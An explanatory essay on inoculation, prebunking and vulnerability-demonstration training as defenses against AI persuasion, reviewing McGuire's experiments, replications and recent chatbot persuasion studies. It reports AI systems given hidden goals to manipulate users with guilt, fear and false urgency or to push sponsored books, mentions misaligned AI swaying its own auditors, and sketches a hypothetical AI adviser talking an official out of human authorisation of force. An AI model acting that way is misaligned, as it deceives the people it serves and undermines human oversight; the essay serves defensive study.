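# Inoculation, prebunking and resistance training as defenses against AI persuasion

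## What resistance to persuasion is and how it is measured

Resistance to persuasion is a person's ability to keep an opinion or decision when someone else tries to change it. Psychologists have studied it in experiments since the early 1960s, when the social psychologist William McGuire suggested that people could acquire it roughly as the body acquires immunity, through a small dose of what they will later face. He called this procedure inoculation, a term still in use. Researchers have since used it in public campaigns and against online misinformation, and have more recently begun to try it against AI chatbots, which can reply to the people they are trying to persuade.

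### Persuasion, manipulation and resistance

Some writers count every form of influence as persuasion, including threats and force, while others reserve the word for giving good reasons. El-Sayed and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, take a middle position, using persuasion to cover rational persuasion, manipulation and mixtures of the two. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, which the listener can examine and reject. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define manipulation as influencing a decision by circumventing or weakening the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is a type of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion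 is distinct because it removes options without affecting the person's judgment of them.

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises a problem for definitions of manipulation as influence that bypasses reason: charm and peer pressure can be manipulative although they do not seem to bypass anyone's reason. Such definitions can also include too much, because someone who simply believes what a colleague tells them is not consciously reasoning, but the colleague is hardly manipulating them.

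"Resistance" is ambiguous too. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, distinguish resistance as an outcome (the attitude did not change) from resistance as a motive (the person was trying to keep it from changing). An attitude may stay the same because the message was weak, so the outcome alone does not prove that anyone tried to resist. People who want to resist can avoid the message, discredit its source, give extra weight to whatever supports their existing view, or rehearse the reasons they already had. They can also engage in counterarguing, which means producing objections, silently or aloud, while receiving the message.

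Few of these habits depend on whether the message is true. A smoker who hears that smoking causes lung cancer, and decides that the risk is low in his family, has resisted persuasion even though the message is true.

Most of the training methods try to strengthen counterarguing, but people may do it less against AI. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise, with a partner who argued the opposite side. Some participants believed the partner was a person and others believed it was an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were facing an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to a belief that an AI's position is fixed, so there is little point in trying to change it.

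### Four defenses

The oldest defense is inoculation, which exposes a person to a weakened persuasive attack, along with a warning and a rebuttal, so that a later full-strength attack has less effect. The part that states the opposing argument and answers it is called refutational preemption. Prebunking applies inoculation to misinformation and can target a specific false claim or a manipulation technique.

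Preparing a rebuttal requires knowing which argument is coming. Technique-based training tries to avoid this requirement by teaching people to recognise a method of manipulation, such as the false dilemma (presenting two options as if there were no others), whatever claim it is used to support. This training adds to people's persuasion knowledge, a term psychologists and marketing researchers use for what a person knows or believes about persuaders' motives and tactics and uses to respond to them.

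How much people gain from learning to spot manipulative tricks depends on how much of a persuader's effect comes from those tricks. In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India either talked with the model Gemini 3 Pro or received a set of information cards. The model had two versions, both with a hidden goal. One was told to use manipulative cues such as guilt, fear and false urgency, and the other was told not to deceive or invent misinformation. On public policy, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained at least one such cue, against 8.8% of the second's, but the two did not differ significantly in how far they moved people. In the finance and health tasks, the first version did better on some outcomes. Judging by the policy result, someone who had learned to spot every guilt trip would probably have escaped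 little of the influence.

Forewarning means telling people beforehand that someone will try to persuade them, or what the message will be about. It supplies no rebuttal, so people must think of their own. Fransen and colleagues report that a warning works better when some time passes before the message arrives, because people use the delay to think of objections.

The last defense is to show people that they are susceptible themselves. Many people have what psychologists call an illusion of invulnerability, the belief that persuasion works on others but not on them. It resembles the optimism bias of the smoker above, who accepts the statistics but thinks they do not apply to him. A trainer lets people fall for a trick and then shows them that they did, hoping they will see that the danger applies to them and try to guard against it.

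In practice the methods overlap, since inoculation normally includes a forewarning. Their protective effects also fade over time after training, which is called decay. A booster is a repeated or shortened session meant to restore the protection.

### The target and the persuader

Much of the work on prebunking concerns a member of the public who sees one false headline. The headline is a fixed text, so it cannot reply to an objection. The reader may not know its source, and fact-checkers may already have addressed its claim. If one reader believes the headline, the direct harm is usually small, and the main worry is the effect of millions of readers believing it.

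When a minister, a senior official or the head of a large company consults an AI system every day, one mistaken belief can become a law, a military order or a product that millions of people use. A system trying to persuade them can return to an argument that failed days earlier. It is also an adaptive persuader, meaning that it changes its arguments and manner in response to how the target reacts. It can tailor its persuasion to the target if it has access to their correspondence and has seen how they make decisions. The target may also trust it, perhaps for the good reason that it has been right about hundreds of earlier questions. It makes little difference to the target whether the aim belongs to the system itself or to someone who controls it.

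*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) mentions the possibility that misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with those of the people who oversee them, could sway consequential decisions, including the judgments of the humans who audit them.

This contrast affects every defense above. People can prepare a rebuttal to a headline, and a forewarning makes sense when there is an identifiable message to warn about. With a daily adviser, the persuasion may have no visible start, and most of the advice may be correct and useful.

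### Attitude shift, and how far AI now moves people

The large experiments on AI persuasion measure attitude shift. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, have a text conversation with a chatbot, and then rate it again. The effect is the difference in mean final ratings between people who had the persuasive conversation and a control group that did not.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, used this method with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The average effect was 9.4 points. They estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of conditions, and 26.1 among participants who had initially disagreed. Conversation was 41% to 52% more effective than a 200-word written message from the same model, which is one reason to be cautious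 about applying results from headlines to chatbots. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

In the 2026 experiments, first released as a preprint in June, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether skilled humans could persuade as well as AI. They analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether a human or an AI was trying to persuade them. Random members of the public moved people 4.7 points relative to the control group, and AI moved them 8.2 points more than that. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, were paid to prepare on issues they had chosen themselves. They managed 8.3 points, and AI was still 4.6 points ahead. After about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, 43 of the debaters reached 9.7 points and trailed by 4.1. Professional canvassers were also less persuasive than AI, and the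 gap was wider when people were asked for money. When asked to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, people who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

These are averages over willing, paid survey participants and are easy to overinterpret. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, compares a shift of about ten points to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring wine. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

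Simon adds that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. That seems right for a campaign trying to reach voters, but attention is much less of an obstacle for a system that an official opens every morning. The experiments do not establish how persuasive such a system would be, because the conversations were between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the questions still to test.

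The effect of a defense is the amount of the shift it prevents. If untrained people move 10 points and trained people move 7, the training prevented 3 points of the shift.

### Cohen's d and the odds ratio

Studies use different scales, so researchers often report Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers are spread. Suppose training prevents 3 points of movement. If the standard deviation is 25 points, d is 0.12, but if it is 10 points, d is 0.30. The usual rule of thumb treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The same 3 points can therefore fall below or above the threshold for a small effect, so it helps to know the raw difference as well.

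Effects on outcomes that either happen or don't, such as signing a petition, are measured with an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the share of people for whom it happens divided by the share for whom it doesn't. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 34% for the most successful class of human persuaders. The odds are 0.92 and 0.52, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.8, but the share of people persuaded is only 1.4 times as large. Readers who take an odds ratio of 1.8 to mean "80% more people" will therefore overestimate the effect.

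An odds ratio of 1.0 means no difference from the comparison group. Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios for a "flip" in belief, where a participant crosses the midpoint of the scale to the side the model argued for, and for "strengthening", where a participant who was neutral or already on that side moves further in that direction. Their comparison group read cards that favoured one side, so a ratio of 1.0 would mean that the AI did no better than the cards, though it could still have had an effect.

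### Telling discernment from suspicion

Training might make people harder to persuade of anything, which would improve all these figures for a bad reason. Fransen and colleagues cite research that found a similar effect, in which exposure to deceptive advertising made people sceptical of unrelated advertisements from other companies.

Signal detection theory distinguishes discernment, the ability to tell reliable from unreliable content, from response bias, a general tendency to accept or reject everything. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) illustrates the difference with Higham's own marking. When he moved from Canada to Britain, he found that his essay marks were too high by local standards, so he lowered them. He had become stricter, but his opinion of which essays were better had not changed.

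To measure discernment and bias, researchers show people a mixture of reliable and unreliable items and ask which are reliable. Let H be the share of reliable items that people call reliable (hits) and F the share of unreliable items that they call reliable (false alarms). Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A d′ of zero means that people are guessing, and higher values mean better discernment. A negative c means a leaning towards acceptance, a positive c a leaning towards rejection.

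Suppose that before any training people call 80% of reliable items and 40% of unreliable items reliable. The z values are 0.84 and −0.25, so d′ is 1.09 and c is −0.29. Two invented training courses then produce these results:

| | Reliable items called reliable (H) | Unreliable items called reliable (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| After training A | 86% | 31% | 1.58 | −0.29 |
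| After training B | 66% | 24% | 1.12 | +0.15 |

Training A improved discernment without changing bias, while Training B made people more suspicious but hardly changed their discernment. Belief in unreliable items fell by 16 points under B and only 9 under A, so testing only unreliable items would have made B look more effective.

The difference matters more when most of what a person hears is true. Suppose an adviser makes 100 statements, 90 of them reliable. Before training, the listener rejects 18 reliable statements and accepts 4 unreliable ones. After training B, the listener rejects about 31 reliable statements and accepts between 2 and 3 unreliable ones. The training prevents one or two errors of acceptance but leads the listener to reject about 13 more reliable statements. That could still be worthwhile if a single error might start a war, but it is not an improvement in judgment.

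Including reliable items does not fully solve the problem if researchers then compare average ratings. Higham and colleagues modelled three ways of using a seven-point scale while holding discernment constant, and the gap between the mean ratings of true and fake news was 1.00, 1.18 and 2.18. They recommend measures based on the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots hits against false alarms at each level of strictness. The area under the curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discernment. Their argument prompted several reanalyses of Bad News, an online game meant to inoculate players against misinformation.

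Both d′ and the area under the curve require items whose reliability is known, but political attitudes have no established correct answer. If trained participants in a trial move 3 points less, they may have avoided errors or rejected good arguments. Researchers can at least check a persuader's individual claims, but the results from the 2026 experiments are discouraging. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

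## McGuire's experiments on refuting an attack before it comes

Inoculation research grew out of alarm about indoctrination. During the Korean War, American soldiers in Chinese-run prison camps signed petitions calling for an end to the war, recorded pleas to their families and publicly confessed to dropping biological weapons. When the fighting ended in 1953, 21 of them chose to stay with their captors. Most prisoners had resisted to some degree, and it is doubtful that all 21 were genuine converts, but many Americans came to the exaggerated conclusion that the Communists had found a way to "brainwash" anyone in their power.

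Until then, persuasion researchers had mostly studied how to make messages more effective. McGuire instead studied how people keep a belief under attack, and why some beliefs that look very firm give way so easily.

### Why unchallenged beliefs are fragile

McGuire's explanation starts from selective exposure, the tendency to protect a belief by avoiding arguments against it. *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) compares the believer to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who seems healthy until the first infection. The believer is very confident, but also very easy to persuade once they encounter a strong counterargument.

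In this situation, the believer has no practice in answering objections and no motive to practise, because the belief seems beyond doubt. McGuire used this lack of motive to explain why people gain little from hearing more reasons for what they already think. They feel that someone is belabouring the obvious and pay little attention. If he was right, a course on the merits of democracy would have done little for a soldier who had never heard a serious case against it. Hearing part of that case, along with the answers, should do more, because it shows that the belief can be attacked. In another paper from the same series, McGuire specifies that the weakened arguments should still be strong enough to stimulate a person's defenses, but not to overcome them.

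To test this, he needed beliefs that his participants had almost never heard anyone question. He called them cultural truisms and chose health advice that American students of the time accepted without thinking, such as "Everyone should brush his teeth after every meal if at all possible". Others concerned yearly chest X-rays, annual visits to the doctor and the benefits of penicillin. Truisms are also practical for an experimenter because nearly everyone starts close to the top of the agreement scale, which leaves plenty of room for an attack to lower the scores and for a defense to limit the drop.

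### The first experiment and its replication

McGuire and his colleague Papageorgis published the first test in 1961. In the first session, students worked through material on several truisms. Some truisms came with a refutational defense, which presented arguments against the belief and then rebutted them. Others came with a supportive defense, which gave only reasons in favour. A control condition had no defense. The students then rated their belief in each truism on a 15-point scale, from "definitely false" (1 to 3) to "definitely true" (13 to 15), and the average ratings were above 13. A few days later they read strong essays attacking the truisms and rated their belief again. McGuire and Papageorgis measured resistance by how little the ratings fell.

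Beliefs fell less after the refutational defense than after the supportive defense or no defense. The paper reports too few statistics to calculate exactly how much less. The experiment's design was also flawed because the same student received different defenses on different truisms, and one defense could have affected the others.

More than sixty years later, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated the experiment with Dutch students, registering their plan in advance. They gave each student only one kind of defense, and used two truisms, one about antibiotics from McGuire's original materials and a new one about the importance of investing in education. The attack came two to seven days after the defense. Among the 679 students in the analysis, average belief changed as follows:

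| Preparation | After the preparation | After the attack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |
| Supportive defense | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
| Refutational defense | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |

The refutational defense prevented 0.82 points of the 2.22-point fall, or 37% of it, while the supportive defense prevented none. The refutational defense's effect was a d of about 0.4, between small and medium in the previous section's terms.

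The replication succeeded, but the drop in belief probably overstates the benefit of inoculation a little. The inoculated students already believed the truisms slightly less before the attack, presumably because they had just read arguments against them. After the attack, their belief was 0.60 points higher than the control group's. The researchers also excluded anyone who scored below 10 on either truism at the first measurement. Because that measurement came after the defense, the exclusion could have removed some people whose belief the defense itself had weakened.

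The result also varied with the topic. On education, belief fell by 1.74 points with the refutational defense and by 3.04 without a defense. On antibiotics, the figures were 1.06 and 1.40, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Fransen and colleagues suggest that the antibiotics essays, by then over sixty years old, may have become less credible.

### When the attack uses a different argument

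In these experiments, researchers call a defense refutational-same if the attack uses the arguments that the defense rebutted, and refutational-different if the attack uses others. The distinction is important for any defense against AI because a language model can produce a new argument in seconds when one fails. If inoculation protects people only against arguments they have already seen rebutted, a model could get around it by switching to others.

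McGuire tested this in the follow-up experiment cited above, with 168 students at the University of Illinois. To keep them from noticing the persuasion, he told them he was developing a test of analytic thinking for selecting senior government personnel. They had five minutes to read each 600-word passage and underline its main points. One defense of annual check-ups, for example, rebutted the claims that universal check-ups would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation among doctors. Some students then read an attack that developed those two claims in detail. Others read that check-ups would turn people into hypochondriacs and lead them to ignore symptoms until the next appointment.

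Students who met neither a defense nor an attack averaged 12.44 on the 15-point scale. The averages after an attack were:

| Preparation before the attack | Attack with rebutted arguments | Attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.94 |
| Supportive arguments only | – | 10.54 |
| Rebuttals only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Rebuttals and supportive arguments | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Students kept almost all of their belief when attacked with arguments they had already seen rebutted, but when the arguments were new, their score of 9.96 was practically the same as that of students with no preparation. Supportive arguments had no significant effect on their own, but combined with rebuttals they prevented about half of the drop in belief that new arguments would otherwise have caused. McGuire thought that the rebuttals gave students a reason to want support for their belief, and that the supportive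 passage supplied it.

In two earlier experiments, including one with Papageorgis, McGuire had instead found that rebuttals alone gave considerable protection against new arguments, though less than against rehearsed ones. Those experiments had left two days or a week between defense and attack, while in this one the attack followed at once. McGuire proposed that people need time to find reasons for a belief they have never had to defend, and that their motivation to look for them fades with time. Protection against new arguments should therefore rise for a while and then decline. This explanation fits all three experiments, but he thought of it after seeing the results, and another difference between the experiments could be responsible.

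In half of the conditions that combined a defense with an attack, students read the attack first. The order made little difference: belief was 12.31 when rebuttals followed the attack and 12.16 when they came before it. A quick answer from a colleague after a persuasive conversation might therefore help as much as preparation, provided the colleague hears about the conversation and knows which argument to answer.

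### What fifty years of experiments support

Banas and Rains (2010), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory*, combined the results of 54 cases. Inoculation produced more resistance than no treatment (average d a little over 0.4) and more than supportive messages (d about 0.2). Refutational-same and refutational-different defenses did not differ significantly. The 54 cases exclude McGuire's own experiments because they were published with too few statistics, so the result does not depend on his data. The meta-analysis is not entirely independent of the replication, since Rains was an author of both.

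If the finding about new arguments holds generally, it is the most encouraging result for inoculation in this literature. It contradicts the 1961 follow-up, in which rebuttals gave no benefit when the attack used different arguments. The reason may be that most of the later studies left some time before the attack or mixed supportive material into their messages, but that is a guess.

The rest of McGuire's theory has less support. He held that inoculation works because people notice a threat to their belief, which motivates them to defend it. Across the studies, Banas and Rains found no significant increase in resistance with greater threat. They also didn't find the predicted rise and fall in resistance as the delay between inoculation and attack grew, though there is some evidence that protection weakens after about 13 days. Their comparison could have missed a real effect of threat, because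 the studies also differed in topic, participants and messages.

In McGuire's theory, rebutting two arguments should protect against a third because a person who feels threatened will find reasons that work against all of them. Without evidence for that step, the protection against new arguments is an average over past experiments with no established explanation. This makes it hard to say whether the protection would persist in situations those experiments did not include, such as an attack by a persuader who looks for whatever the target cannot answer. The "different" arguments in the experiments were another pair that the researchers had written beforehand.

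### Contested beliefs and recent tests

Few political beliefs worth protecting are truisms, and McGuire doubted that his findings would carry over to controversial beliefs. People who know that others disagree with them already have a motive to collect reasons for their views, so he expected supportive arguments to work better for them than for his students. He also thought they might avoid reading rebuttals, because these would remind them how strong the other side's case was.

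People now believe McGuire's truisms less strongly. When Fransen and colleagues tested the truisms on 56 students before their replication, no truism had an average belief score of 13, and the lowest average was 6.25. In the main experiment, they excluded 188 people whose belief in one or both truisms was too weak. They suggest that people now meet so many conflicting opinions that they vary more in their views on matters that once seemed obvious.

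Researchers had meanwhile begun testing inoculation in political disputes. During the 1988 US presidential campaign, Michael Pfau and colleagues prepared voters for attacks on the candidates. The Republicans were accusing the Democratic candidate of being lenient on crime. One message answered that charge, another set out other parts of his programme, and the two protected voters about equally well. This result agrees with the meta-analysis, and it comes from a harder test than toothbrushing because voters had already heard both sides.

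Some later researchers have also given inoculation messages to people who do not hold the belief the messages defend, which is called therapeutic inoculation. The message then has to change their minds before it can protect the new opinion. This seems hard to distinguish from persuasion with a defensive component, and a success would provide little evidence about whether someone can protect a commitment they already have.

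In *Prebunking Elections Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair, van der Linden and colleagues (2024) used a language model to help write rebuttals of rumours about American elections. They tested the rebuttals in August 2024 on 4,293 registered voters in two waves. Voters who read the rebuttals believed the rumours less, whichever party they supported, and the difference was still there a week later. Because a language model writes quickly, a campaign can answer a new rumour while it is spreading. But the rebuttals addressed specific rumours, so this is evidence for refutational-same protection. Voters did not face a persuader who could move on to another claim.

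Other attempts have failed, including a 2024 study in which a group including the political scientist Brendan Nyhan found that inoculation did not neutralise misinformation. Fransen and colleagues note that the older literature, though positive on average, also contains null and negative results. It is reasonable to expect a modest benefit from any one programme, with a real chance of none.

Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, used a chatbot built on GPT-4o as the trainer. It acts as a debate partner that leads people to work out and rehearse rebuttals to health misinformation. Each of 65 participants took four lessons on different topics. In one they talked to the chatbot, in another they researched and wrote a refutation, in a third they only read supportive material, and in the fourth they had no preparation. They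 rated a true claim on McGuire's 15-point scale before the preparation, after it, and again after reading a five-paragraph attack that misused scientific citations.

The chatbot produced more resistance than reading or writing once the analysis adjusted for people's initial susceptibility. Szabó and colleagues call its advantage over the traditional methods "nuanced", and the study had 65 participants, so the result should be treated as preliminary. The attack also came immediately after the lesson, which would be the least favourable timing if McGuire was right about delay.

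A conversational trainer could in principle address the main weakness of prepared rebuttals, because it can keep inventing objections that the trainee has not heard. This experiment did not test that, since the final attack was a fixed text. Training an official this way would also create a security risk, because a persuader who obtained the transcripts would learn which arguments the official can answer and which give him trouble.

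### Preparing an official for three arguments

Suppose that a defense official is committed to a rule that a human being must authorise every use of force. He consults an AI system daily on operations, and he worries that it, or someone who controls it, might try to talk him out of the rule. With his staff he picks the three likeliest arguments against it and prepares an answer to each:

- Human authorisation is too slow when an enemy's weapons react in seconds. (Defensive systems can buy time, and a false alarm is most dangerous when nobody has time to check it.)
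- The system identifies targets more accurately than people do. (Its accuracy comes from tests, and an enemy will try to create conditions that the tests did not cover.)
- Rival states have already dropped the requirement. (Their willingness to risk an accidental attack does not make the risk smaller.)

McGuire's figures can illustrate how much the official's preparation helps, if we treat his commitment as a score on the 15-point scale. It starts at 12.44, and an attack without any preparation would lower it to 9.94. In the first case, the persuader has a fixed message, such as a lobbyist's briefing paper, and there is an 80% chance that it uses one of the three arguments. The official's score falls to 12.16 if it does and to 9.96 if it doesn't, so the average is 0.8 × 12.16 + 0.2 × 9.96, or 11.72. On average, his preparation prevents 1.78 of the 2.50 points he would otherwise lose.

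An adaptive persuader raises the question of speed, gets a fluent and well-organised answer, and moves on to an argument the staff did not anticipate. It points out that over the past year the official approved all 212 requests, in an average of forty seconds each. It argues that his signature added no judgment to these decisions and let everyone else feel that someone had checked. It says it would be more honest for him to approve a careful set of rules once a year and let the system apply them, and that a human would still be authorising the use of force.

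None of his three answers addresses this argument. He can accept it without giving up his commitment, only changing his idea of what the commitment requires, so he may not recognise it as the attack he prepared for. On McGuire's figures he ends at 9.96, and the preparation has saved him 0.02 points. The persuader did not need his rebuttals in advance. It only had to identify which arguments he answered well and try a different one, and it could try a fifth or a sixth on later days.

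These numbers come from students reading about check-ups and penicillin, so they can illustrate the mechanism but cannot be used to predict what would happen to an official. If the average in the meta-analysis applied to him, the preparation would protect him against the fourth argument about as well as against the other three, and the persuader would gain nothing by switching. But that average might not hold when the persuader chooses the new argument based on how the target responded, and none of the experiments described here tested that.

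The 1961 results do suggest a better way to prepare. Students with both rebuttals and supportive arguments scored 11.25 against new arguments, instead of 9.96. For the official, this would mean writing down why he wants the rule in the first place. Perhaps he wants someone to examine the evidence for each target, and someone who can be held responsible for a mistake. He can then compare any new argument with those purposes, including one he has never heard. If his approvals have become automatic, nobody is examining the evidence, and the remedy that fits his own reasons is to slow the approvals down. Approving rules once a year would make the problem permanent. (Whether he should nevertheless have been persuaded is a separate question, which depends on the merits of the argument.)

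He would also do well to prepare some days ahead and return to the subject within a couple of weeks. The evidence on timing is weak, but this takes little effort and is consistent with both McGuire's hypothesis and the hint of decay in the meta-analysis.

McGuire's students had to read a single authoritative-sounding text from a source they did not know. He thought it risky to assume that the same defenses would work when people chose to listen, or when the challenge came from friends or from an authority figure in the room. This official chooses to listen when he opens a conversation with an adviser he trusts, and he may well regard the adviser as an authority.

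## Showing people that they themselves can be fooled

The official with three prepared answers believed that someone could talk him out of his rule. Many people in his position would not prepare, because they would agree that AI systems are persuasive and that some of their colleagues are gullible, but regard their own judgment as safe. *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues, 2002) tested whether this belief stops people from using a defense they have learned, and whether letting them fall for a trick first makes a difference.

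### The fake stockbroker

The study taught students a rule for deciding when to listen to an authority figure who recommends a product in an advertisement. The authority must be genuine, not a model dressed as one, and must be an expert on the product. A doctor recommending a medicine passes, but an actor in a white coat fails, and so does a real doctor recommending a car.

In the first experiment, some students learned this rule from examples, and a control group read material about advertising that did not teach it. Both groups then rated advertisements. Students who had learned the rule found the illegitimate authorities less persuasive than the control group did, and trusted the legitimate ones no less.

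The second experiment tested whether students would apply the rule after the lesson. They still showed resistance days later, outside the laboratory, to advertisements that had not appeared in the training.

The third experiment added the step the work is known for. One group learned the rule and was also told that they were vulnerable to fake authorities. Another group first looked at an advertisement featuring a "stockbroker" and wrote down how convincing they found it. They then learned that the stockbroker was a model, and that the advertisement had fooled them if they had found it even somewhat convincing. A control group received neither treatment. The second group resisted the illegitimate advertisements most, and merely telling students that they were vulnerable had a smaller effect.

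Sagarin and colleagues attribute this to the illusion of invulnerability. Checking every expert's credentials takes effort, and people will not make that effort if they think they would spot a fake anyway. They can learn the rule and still think it is only for other people. On this account, training has to convey that the persuader is manipulating people unfairly and that the manipulation works on the trainees too.

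The explanation is plausible, but the third experiment does not isolate it. The students in the demonstration group had also examined an advertisement closely, committed to a judgment and received feedback on it, and any of these could help people absorb a lesson. The delayed test was part of the second experiment, before the demonstration had been added, so it is evidence that the rule lasts for some days, but not that the feeling of vulnerability does.

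No direct replication of these experiments appears to have been published in the more than twenty years since, which is a serious gap for a result cited so often in discussions of resistance. The nearest support comes from a study that used a different procedure. *Comparing the impact of explicit and implicit resistance induction strategies* (2014) found that reminding people of an occasion when someone had tried to influence them helped them resist as much as an explicit warning did, and took less mental effort. Such a reminder also makes the danger more personal, but it only asks people to remember an attempt at influence, and they may well remember one that failed.

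### Why people think it happens to others

The evidence for the illusion is much stronger than the evidence for the treatment. Communication researchers call it the third-person effect when people believe that the media influence others more than themselves. Across 32 published and unpublished studies, the gap between people's estimates of the effect on themselves and on others averaged r = 0.50, which corresponds to a d of about 1.15. Some people who think they are hard to persuade must be right, but the belief is too common to be true of everyone who holds it.

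The gap depends on whether being influenced is embarrassing. *The first-person effect*, a reanalysis limited to advertising, found the usual pattern for undesirable messages, with people claiming to be less influenced than others (d = 0.83, from 27 results). They claimed to be more influenced than others by desirable messages, where being influenced reflects well on people (d = −0.47, from 7 results).

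In many offices, consulting a capable AI system reflects well on a person. In the experiments in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants moved towards the AI's position by 15.4 points on factual claims and 10.9 on opinions. They also reported more influence on the factual claims, so they were at least partly aware of the influence. An official may readily say that an AI adviser shapes his thinking, as a good briefing does, and still deny that it could mislead him. Only the denial would hinder training, since he already accepts that the AI influences him.

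A related obstacle is the bias blind spot, the tendency to see biases in other people's thinking more than in one's own. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), who named it, found that people rated themselves less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates and fellow travellers at an airport. A replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) found a self-other gap of about d = 1. In one of the 2002 follow-up studies, people who had rated themselves better than average read how the better-than-average bias might have affected their answers, but they insisted that their answers had been accurate. This fits the weak result for students whom Sagarin and colleagues only told about their vulnerability, since people can read a description of a bias and apply it to somebody else.

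Replications of related findings suggest that the illusion is real but its size varies. FORRT's *Why it won't happen to me*, an entry in a database of replications, concerns a 1984 study of optimism about one's own risks. Chan and Feldman repeated the study in 2020 and found the same effect, but weaker (d = −0.40). FORRT's *Self–other judgments and perceived vulnerability to victimization* records a mixed outcome for a 1986 study of perceived vulnerability to misfortune.

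### Confident and successful people

None of the research above tested people of high rank, so it is only a guess that rank strengthens the illusion and that powerful people need the demonstration most. Rank might have this effect because powerful people have often been right, which is partly how they got their jobs, and their subordinates have reasons not to mention the times when someone fooled them. The nearest evidence from a high-status profession is that many doctors believe gifts from drug companies do not sway them.

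Intelligence does not seem to remove the illusion. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that students who did better on cognitive tests had a bias blind spot at least as large as other students'. In research on the third-person effect, the gap was larger among college students than among other people, though students differ from the rest of the population in age as well as education.

Some evidence suggests that experts are partly right to feel safe. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI assistant used participants' personal information to argue for changes in how they ranked a set of options. People who rated their own expertise highly changed their rankings less than people who rated it low, although they expressed more moral trust in the AI. Their confidence was in their knowledge of the subject, however, and a minister or chief executive has to decide on many subjects that he knows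 only through his advisers.

Participants in the same study often recognised, without being told, that the AI was using what it knew about them. Their rankings changed anyway, and they did not think worse of the AI for it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbots with about 150 participants, similarly found that people who scored higher on a test of spotting misinformation flagged more of the chatbot's manipulation (r = 0.19) but were not significantly less likely to comply with it (r = −0.07). This analysis was exploratory, and participants took the test after the conversation. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that people are safe from a persuader just because they can see what it is doing.

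This complicates the theory behind the demonstration. If people comply even while watching the trick happen, then convincing them that they are vulnerable helps but isn't enough. They also need a way to resist, which the students in 2002 had because they were given a rule for what to check.

### What people do once they know

Learning that they were fooled could make people careful for years, make them defensive, or embarrass them briefly and change nothing. The longest-running test is probably the practice of sending staff fake phishing emails, although clicking a phishing link, unlike being persuaded, is plainly a mistake. Experiments with AI offer some evidence about the first few minutes after people learn they were fooled.

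In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular readers of e-books chose a book to receive from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. Among participants who used a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% picked one and only 22.3% reported noticing any bias. Among those who used an ordinary search page, 22.4% picked a sponsored book. Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar. The researchers next revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the same choice again.

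After the reveal, the share of participants who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points from roughly 35%, which means about one keeper in seven gave the book up. That average includes people whose book was not sponsored, so the reaction may have been stronger among those the chatbot had steered. The researchers interpret the drop as a reaction against manipulation. Most keepers still stayed with their choice, though not necessarily out of defensiveness, since people can look forward to a book that someone was promoting. The drop was just as large among participants who had seen "Sponsored" labels and a warning from the start, which suggests that they learned something from the reveal that they had not learned from the labels.

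The result is worse for opinions. Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 2,582 people write about social issues with an assistant that suggested biased completions (*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, a preprint that *Science Advances* published in March 2026 under a different title). The participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, most of them denied that it had influenced their thinking. Participants who were debriefed about the bias straight after writing had shifted as far as everyone else, and Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped."

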